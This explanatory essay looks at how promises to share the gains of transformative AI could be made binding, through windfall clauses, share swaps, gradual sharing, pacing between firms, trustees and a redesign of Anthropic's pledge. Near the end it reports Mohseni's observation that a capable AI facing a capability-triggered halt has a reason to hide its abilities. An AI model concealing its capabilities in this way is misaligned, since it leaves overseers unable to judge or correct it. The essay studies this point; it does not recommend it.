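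Courts can sometimes order a party to do what it promised instead of paying damages. English courts rarely do this for promises to pay money, and they don't do it for promises that are purely gifts. A deed could therefore make the contract valid but leave the distributor without this remedy. Courts are more willing to grant it when the promise concerns something unique, such as shares unavailable elsewhere, so a promise of special shares may be safer than a promise of cash. *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes the lack of good remedies as the clause's most serious legal problem, and one that is hard to fix.

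### Moving the windfall out of reach

A firm could also try to arrange its finances so that it never owes anything. O'Keefe and colleagues have answers to the obvious methods. If the firm books its profits in a subsidiary, the contract can count the whole group's profits. If it pays everything out to shareholders first, it breaks the law, since a company must allow for its debts before paying dividends.

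If the winner sells the technology to a firm that hasn't signed the contract, the sale price counts as profit. Suppose the technology would earn 1,000 units and the winner would owe 400 of them. If the winner sells it for 1,000, it still owes 400, so its shareholders are no better off.

This last answer depends on the price being right. Suppose a signatory's controlling shareholder thinks one division will probably produce the windfall, and hardly anyone else does. The signatory could sell the division to a company that hasn't signed in exchange for shares, then pass those shares on to its own shareholders. Outsiders would consider a modest price fair, and at that price the signatory owes nothing. When the windfall comes, the same people collect it through their new shares. To undo the sale, the distributor might have to prove what the division was really worth and that both companies acted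 in bad faith.

American contract law requires parties to carry out a contract in good faith, which would help against tricks of this kind. English courts have traditionally been hostile to such duties, so an English contract would have to list the forbidden transactions, and its drafters probably wouldn't think of them all.

### Would the clause make the race safer?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to a 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has some capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins everybody is equal to the winner's safety. Let $e$ be how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, where 0 is no worse than winning itself and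 1 is as bad as the disaster. If the firms know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, the winner chooses

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Firms cut corners when the race is close or when they can't bear to lose it.

Now suppose every firm pledges a share $\tau$ of the prize to good causes, and let $w$ be how bad it considers this use of the money on the same scale. Losers share in the benefit of the donations, so losing is less painful. The firms behave as if $e$ had shrunk to

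$$e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}.$$

The table shows this calculation for a leader ahead by 0.2, with $e=0.5$ and $w=0.2$. A payoff of 0 means the disaster happens, and a payoff of 1 means the leader wins and keeps everything.

| Share pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
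| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The winner more than doubles its payoff by pledging about two-thirds of the prize, because it is then much less likely to destroy the prize. In this example, both firms gain from some pledge as long as they see the donations as less than about 71 per cent as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues find that firms generally gain more when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway only loses by joining the pledge.

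The paper describes the clause as credible because firms that signed early would usually still prefer it to no clause after learning who was ahead. That gives them a reason not to withdraw during the race, but the model simply assumes that the winner pays once the race is over. In the table, a winner that has pledged 65 per cent gets 0.87 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't.

Rivals' doubts about payment would also make the race more dangerous. If everyone thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the winner will pay, the pledge has the same effect as one half as large, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 100 per cent to about 55 per cent.

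The model's version of the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This removes the fear of being the only one to give something up, but it also lets a single firm or foreign government block the clause by not signing. Firms that openly coordinated to get everyone to sign would also face the competition-law problem.

### If the chief executive spends the money

The model assumes that all firms value the donations equally. But if the winner's chief executive chooses the causes, she will like her own choices, while her rivals may dislike them as much as they dislike her winning. In that case, the clause doesn't reduce how much she wants to win or how much they want to avoid losing, so it doesn't make the race any safer.

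The clause could even make the race worse. Suppose she owns 2 per cent of a firm whose profits reach half of world product. Without the clause, her own share of the profits is 1 per cent of world product. With it, she directs donations worth nearly 22 per cent. She can't spend the donations on herself, but rich people often care more about politics than about personal luxuries, and a rival who hates her politics has a new reason to beat her. The donations would also come out of profits that would otherwise go to a wide range of shareholders, including pension funds and perhaps the rival himself.

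This objection applies more to a badly designed distributor than to the clause itself. If all firms named the same independent beneficiaries in advance, the winner would have no such prize to spend. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest elected decision-makers, a role for international organisations and outside review. But they also suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign.

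### Has anybody signed?

No leading AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause as of late 2026. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report, which lists OpenAI's cap on investors' profits as a precedent, but the cap ended in 2025.

Anthropic's public benefit fund is probably the closest substitute. It will hold shares, so its wealth will grow with the company's, and Anthropic can contribute without waiting for a windfall. But Anthropic controls the fund, so no independent distributor could take the company to court.

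A firm that signed in 2019 would have given up little, partly because a windfall seemed so remote. Investors now value the leading developers at around a trillion dollars or more, so a firm that signed today would give up money its shareholders expect.

### When the debtor outgrows the court

Careful drafting can probably solve many of these problems while the firm is rich and the state can enforce its laws. Judges can freeze the firm's accounts, seize its data centres and jail executives who defy court orders.

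O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the rule of law might not survive a windfall. A firm in the 50 per cent band would earn at least 10 per cent of world product, about twice what the United States government collects in taxes. It could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or use its AI to find loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing courts with a long international reach, and giving the distributor shares in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit. These measures would help if the firm used legal arguments to avoid paying. But a firm willing to bribe judges could also refuse to hand over the AI, and the distributor would have to ask the same judges to force it to comply.

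A rich company can still be weaker than the state it is based in. Around 1800 the East India Company had a larger army than Britain's and broke promises to Indian rulers with little fear of punishment. Yet Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 and ended its rule in India in 1858. The company's directors, shareholders and charter were all in London, where its army couldn't protect them. An AI firm with its headquarters and data centres in a strong state would be similarly vulnerable until it could protect them from that state.

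Fear of the state can also lead a firm to give money away. O'Keefe and colleagues describe Union Minière, a Belgian company whose Congo mine supplied uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made. A firm that no state could nationalise would not have the fear of nationalisation as a reason to give.

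The state may also want the windfall for itself. The clause doesn't prevent a government from taxing the profits, and if it took most of them for its own citizens, the distributor would have little to spend abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues want a fair global tax to replace the firm's duty to pay, but not a badly designed national one. The distributor could do little to stop the firm's own government from replacing the duty with such a national tax.

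If the winner is a state, it controls the courts that would hear the claim. Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that states could agree to share any output above, say, 90 per cent of the world's total. The United States once made a promise that was just as easy to measure when it sold bonds repayable in gold. Congress cancelled the promise in June 1933, during the Depression, and in January 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cut the dollar's value in gold by about 40 per cent. A bondholder named John Perry sued. In 1935 the Supreme Court decided that Congress had no power to cancel the promise, but that Perry hadn't shown any loss, so he got nothing extra. Congress then barred new lawsuits over the matter from 1936.

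Perry was an American citizen suing under a constitution his government mostly respected. A defeated rival claiming half of the future would have to sue in the winner's courts, under laws the winner could change before the case ended.

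## What would make a promise enforce itself?

A defeated rival that has no hope in the winner's courts needs a promise that the winner will keep without them. A promise is self-enforcing if its maker prefers to keep it at every later date, with no outside enforcer. Nobody has designed a pledge about transformative AI that clearly meets this standard, but economists and political scientists have found features that bring other promises closer to it. Since a winner can break a promise, get others to release it or stop caring, three questions apply to each feature:

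- Does breaking the promise still cost the winner a lot after it has won?
- Would the people who could release the winner refuse to do so?
- Does the promise hold if the winner's leaders come to want something else?

### Handing over part of the prize early

Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) compares some business arrangements to exchanging hostages. A party that hands the other side something valuable, and will lose it by cheating, has a reason to keep its promise even without a court to enforce it. Williamson adds that a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the plainer one, because the other ruler will be less tempted to hold on to her even if the king honors his promise.

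In the two-power example, no hostage made of today's wealth could outweigh the 5,000 units that the winner gains by breaking its promise. Williamson's advice also has a drawback if the parties can renegotiate, because someone who has no use for the hostage they hold will sell it back cheaply.

The stake therefore has to grow with the prize. The usual way to secure a bet is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the result is known, but Forethought points out that nobody can put wealth in escrow before it exists. Whether present wealth can be used instead depends on how society distributes the new resources. If governments auction the stars, as the United States began to auction radio frequencies in the 1990s, someone who wins a bet paid in today's money can use the winnings to buy more stars. If every citizen instead receives an equal "star credit", and the credits are worth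 far more than all existing wealth, today's money will hardly matter.

Shares avoid this difficulty because they exist now and their value follows the company's. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies with shareholders from all over the world build AGI, under stronger corporate governance and government rules. People in countries that go on to lose the race could then own part of the winner before anyone knows who it will be. If the two powers put their AI projects into companies and swapped half the shares today, each would already own half of the winner's 10,000 units when the race ended.

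A winner that has only promised to pay half can break its promise by doing nothing. If its rival already owns half the shares, the winner has to cancel them, which requires directors, registrars and judges to cooperate. Doing so would still gain the winner 5,000 units, so the swap protects the rival only if enough of those people refuse. States sometimes take control of foreigners' property. In 2022, for example, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which they could do because institutions under their control held them. Bostrom's proposal includes measures against expropriation, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could probably override them.

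Early ownership protects a promise fairly well against a change of values, since new leaders who don't care about the promise have to act against it instead of merely neglecting it. It gives poor protection against release by consent if the owners can sell, because people who received shares in an AI company might sell them cheaply, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers. Banning sales for some decades would help, but it would also stop poor shareholders from spending the money when they need it. A ban on selling votes has more precedent, since most democracies already have one.

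### Raising the stakes gradually

Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) studies partners who each suspect the other may be a cheat and who can choose how much to put at risk over time. If they start with low stakes and raise them gradually, a cheat must either betray early, when little is at risk, or behave well for a long time to reach the larger prizes.

Growth from 10 units to 10,000 takes about ten doublings, and the last one adds half of the total. Suppose the two powers agree to share each doubling equally, and one of them keeps its word nine times but takes all of the tenth. It ends up with about 7,500 units, 2,500 more than if it had kept its word, and the other power has about 2,500. If all the sharing were left until the end, breaking the promise would gain it about twice as much and leave the other power with one unit.

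Gradual sharing reduces the temptation to cheat and leaves the victim able to retaliate, but it is less good at showing whom to trust. A contender that plans to cheat on the tenth doubling has good reason to behave well on the first nine, because the tenth is worth as much as all the others together. Small steps are more useful against a change of values, since a power whose new leaders have lost interest in the promise will probably start missing transfers while the amounts are still small.

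Forethought suggests a version for states that it calls staged renegotiation. The first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate over the rest near the end of that time. Any later review favours whoever has pulled ahead by then, so the scheme suits rivals that expect to stay roughly level.

Rivals can also avoid one large final transfer by exchanging things continuously. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard has a reason to keep its side of the pact as long as it wants the next discovery. But when being first is worth a great deal, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

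### Growing at the same pace

As Forethought suggests, the rivals could also try to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches, so that neither ever wins outright. Arms control treaties such as SALT and START worked similarly, with satellites and inspectors checking how many weapons each side had. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even limited defences, so that each side remained vulnerable and had less to gain by attacking.

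Forethought thinks rivals might likewise agree to leave open some way of disabling each other's AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) develops this idea as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states expect their rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance.

If the balance holds, this arrangement does better on breach cost than anything else considered here, because the other side can still do serious harm. It also withstands a change of values, since a hostile new leader still faces an equal. Neither power would sell its protection cheaply while it had so much to protect. (The two could still agree to divide up what belongs to everyone else.)

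The balance may not hold, though. Forethought worries that a power might easily hide a buildup of the decisive technologies from inspectors. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" and thought one side could too easily break out of one. If capability doubles every four months, a power that secretly races for a year becomes eight times as capable as one that stands still. Cheating on missile treaties mattered less, because a country that hid a hundred missiles gained little over a rival with thousands.

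### Two firms that slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. They wrote the paper in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei called on developers to pace the frontier. The firms in their model sign no agreement, so any restraint has to enforce itself.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, there is a constant chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ when it races and shrink at a smaller rate $\beta$ when its rival races.

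In the simplest case, the yearly risk above the threshold is a fixed number $\lambda$. Firms that start level can then keep pace with the threshold indefinitely only if

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

Below that level, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing forever is itself an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone, as long as

$$\lambda \le (1-g)\,\alpha.$$

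The second limit is higher because a firm loses ground to its rival if it slows down alone, but not if both slow down. Suppose $\alpha$ is 40 per cent a year, $\beta$ is 20 per cent, safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits by 25 per cent a year. The table gives the value of each course in years' worth of current profits.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Stable outcomes |
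|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 15% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing |

At 15 per cent, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. A promise nobody can enforce may help here, because it could be enough to change what each firm expects.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

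They describe two ways to keep the firms to the agreed pace. In one, any departure from it sets off a race that never ends. Like other permanent punishments, this threat is weak because both firms would prefer to call the race off. In the other, a firm that gets ahead waits for its rival to catch up before they continue together. This is closer to penance, so it should be harder to renegotiate away, and with these profit functions it works under the same condition on risk.

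Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when a model reaches the market, the rival can cheat and build up a lead before the firm responds. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing survives a delay of up to about four years in the example with a 15 per cent risk, but only about eight months with an 11 per cent risk. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Evaluators would need to publish only how fast a company is moving, not its methods. METR did this for Anthropic in October 2026 despite heavy redactions.

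In this model, a firm can outgrow its rival but can't eliminate it or protect itself from the shared disaster. The model therefore explains restraint during a race better than restraint after one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic even about the race. It argues that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because they suffer it whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect their choice. The two results seem to differ on whether holding back reduces the danger. It does if a rival sees the restraint and responds in kind. If the rival will deploy its system anyway, a firm that waits suffers the same catastrophe and also loses the prize.

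### How much is a believable promise worth?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a larger field of firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone. As more firms join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

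Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

If one firm can convince the others that it will move slowly, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A selfish firm therefore has a reason to want its promise to bind it. But this depends on the others believing the promise, which is time-inconsistent because once its rivals had slowed down, the firm would do better by moving a little faster than it promised. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim that commitment devices help only "in some environments".

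*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models promises backed by a penalty. Developers may commit to working safely or decline, and only those who commit and then cut corners face punishment. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, society in the model does better with safe development once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33 per cent, but developers left to themselves choose it only above about 78 per cent. Allowing voluntary commitments makes unsafe work much rarer between those two thresholds, and developers who never committed stay free to take risks that are worth taking.

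The penalty in this model is a loss of speed. Either the other developer imposes it, possibly slowing itself down too, or an outside institution does. This could deter a company that is still racing, but losing speed matters less to one that has already won.

### People the winner cannot replace

A winner still has people around it, and political scientists have studied how such people hold rulers to their word. In Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups, so he can rob one and share the proceeds with the other. Suppose a winner takes 100 units that it owes its engineers and gives 20 to its security staff. The security staff would lose those 20 units by defending the engineers, so they will do it only if they expect the engineers to defend them next time. Both groups must also agree on what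 counts as robbery. A written constitution helps because everybody can see when the ruler has broken it.

Roger Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem* (2008) explains why a ruler might create a check on himself. Someone fighting for power has to promise rewards to his supporters, who know that he could cheat them one at a time after winning. They will trust him more if there is a court or council where they would all find out if he cheated one of them, and he would lose everyone's support. A contender therefore recruits better if it sets up such a council before it wins. This is one of the few safeguards that a purely selfish contender would choose.

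An AI company could use both ideas by writing its pledge into employment contracts, listing the acts that would break it, and giving staff a forum that managers can't close. AI researchers have shown that they can act together. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

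But that second case gives reason to worry about relying on staff to protect a pledge. The employees defeated the nonprofit's board, whose job was to guard OpenAI's mission, and many of them owned stakes whose value depended on the company's future. People who can act together will protect a promise only if they want it kept. A winner could also pay each of them to release it from the promise, since the public has no seat on the council. The arrangement protects better against a change of leaders, because a new leader inherits the same staff and the same forum, at least until AI systems can do the staff's work.

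States can make themselves hard to replace too. Forethought suggests that two powers could merge functions they both perform, as members of the European Union gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies. It also cites a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib that rivals develop frontier AI jointly. A state that broke the deal would lose systems that neither side could run alone. This protection would weaken as AI made it easier for one side to rebuild what it had lost.

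### Giving the decision to someone else

Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 article *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* offers another solution for a government that promises low inflation and is later tempted to break its word. The government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, because she will want to keep the promise. Rogoff adds that she shouldn't care only about inflation, or she would respond badly to shocks.

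A contender in the AI race could similarly give control of the shares, or the right to approve certain decisions, to a body whose members want the pledge kept. This makes release by consent less likely, for the same reason as the promise of the nobleman's wife. A rival government may sell its claim, but trustees who can't profit from a release have little reason to grant one. The arrangement also protects the pledge if the winner's leaders change their minds, although the trustees may change too. The trustees need the judgement Rogoff wanted in his banker, because it does some harm to bind a winner that has learned its pledge was a mistake.

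Delegation can fail because the winner may take the decision back. Turkey's president, for example, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. Anthropic delegated some control to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can eventually choose most of its directors. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

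AI systems might one day make more reliable enforcers. Forethought imagines each power handing authority to systems that would retaliate automatically against a breach, like a more refined version of the Soviet "Dead Hand" nuclear system, or that would damage their own side if it cheated. The powers could also build an impartial AI-controlled military together. Forethought worries that outsiders would struggle to verify what a rival's system does, that officials may find these arrangements too strange to trust, and that an enforcer strong enough to work has always been worth capturing, though it hopes joint design could prevent that. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a more modest arbitrator that would only check whether the parties mean what they promise. Its builders would have to keep it far more capable than the systems it judged, which would be expensive,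 and it might still fail to understand them. Forethought is "fairly unsure" that a great-power deal is possible, but "more hopeful than not".

### Binding the winner while others are still strong

All of these features require the future winner's agreement, so much depends on when others ask for it. In Mohseni's two-period model of humans bargaining with AI, the weaker side can still halt the stronger side's progress in the first period. If it doesn't, the terms in the second period reflect the stronger side's greater power.

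Suppose halting leaves the weaker side with 40 units and the stronger side with 60. Continuing would raise the total to 1,000, but the stronger side would then give the weaker side only 30. So the weaker side halts, and the two sides split 100 units instead of 1,000. If the stronger side could bind itself now to hand over 100 units later, both would want to continue.

Mohseni adds that the device has to bind a party that may later outthink its enforcer, and that the parties bargain over its terms, which reflect each side's strength at the time. Commitments therefore work best if the parties build them while the weaker side still has leverage.

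Mohseni also shows why the trigger for a halt needs to be chosen carefully. If others will stop any AI that proves highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it means well. A company that promised to pause at a certain level of capability would have a similar reason to hide its progress.

### Redesigning Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's pledge of 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund has the advantage that the company can transfer the shares before the race is over, but the fund belongs to Anthropic itself.

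In one stronger version, Anthropic would give the 5 per cent outright to an independent trust. The extra shares that the board may now choose to add as the company's value rises would transfer automatically. Institutions in several countries would appoint the trustees, who could spend the dividends but couldn't sell the shares or release Anthropic from later transfers. The trust could also veto moves that would dilute its stake. Without that veto, Anthropic could issue nine new shares to other people for every existing one and reduce the trust's holding from 5 per cent to 0.5. Employment contracts would list the acts that break the pledge, and staff would elect a council that could publish evidence of a breach.

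| | As announced | Redesigned, while courts can restrain Anthropic | Redesigned, after a decisive win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of breaking it | Low, mostly bad publicity | High, because Anthropic must take property from an owner that can sue | Uncertain, depending on whether staff and officials obey |
| Protection against release by consent | Poor, because Anthropic controls the fund | Good, because the trustees have no power to release it | Fair, if Anthropic can't replace the trustees |
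| Protection against a change of values | Poor, because new leaders inherit the fund | Good, unless the trustees change too | Fair, because new leaders must seize the shares to escape |

The redesigned pledge is much better in the middle column but only somewhat better in the last, because a company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore both the courts and the trust's veto. The trust would then depend on staff who might already be replaceable. Even a perfect version would secure only money, not a say in what Anthropic builds.

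Anthropic's investors would also have to accept that the company could no longer recover the shares in a crisis. They may be easier to persuade before the company goes public than afterwards, when many new shareholders will have paid a price based on the weaker pledge.
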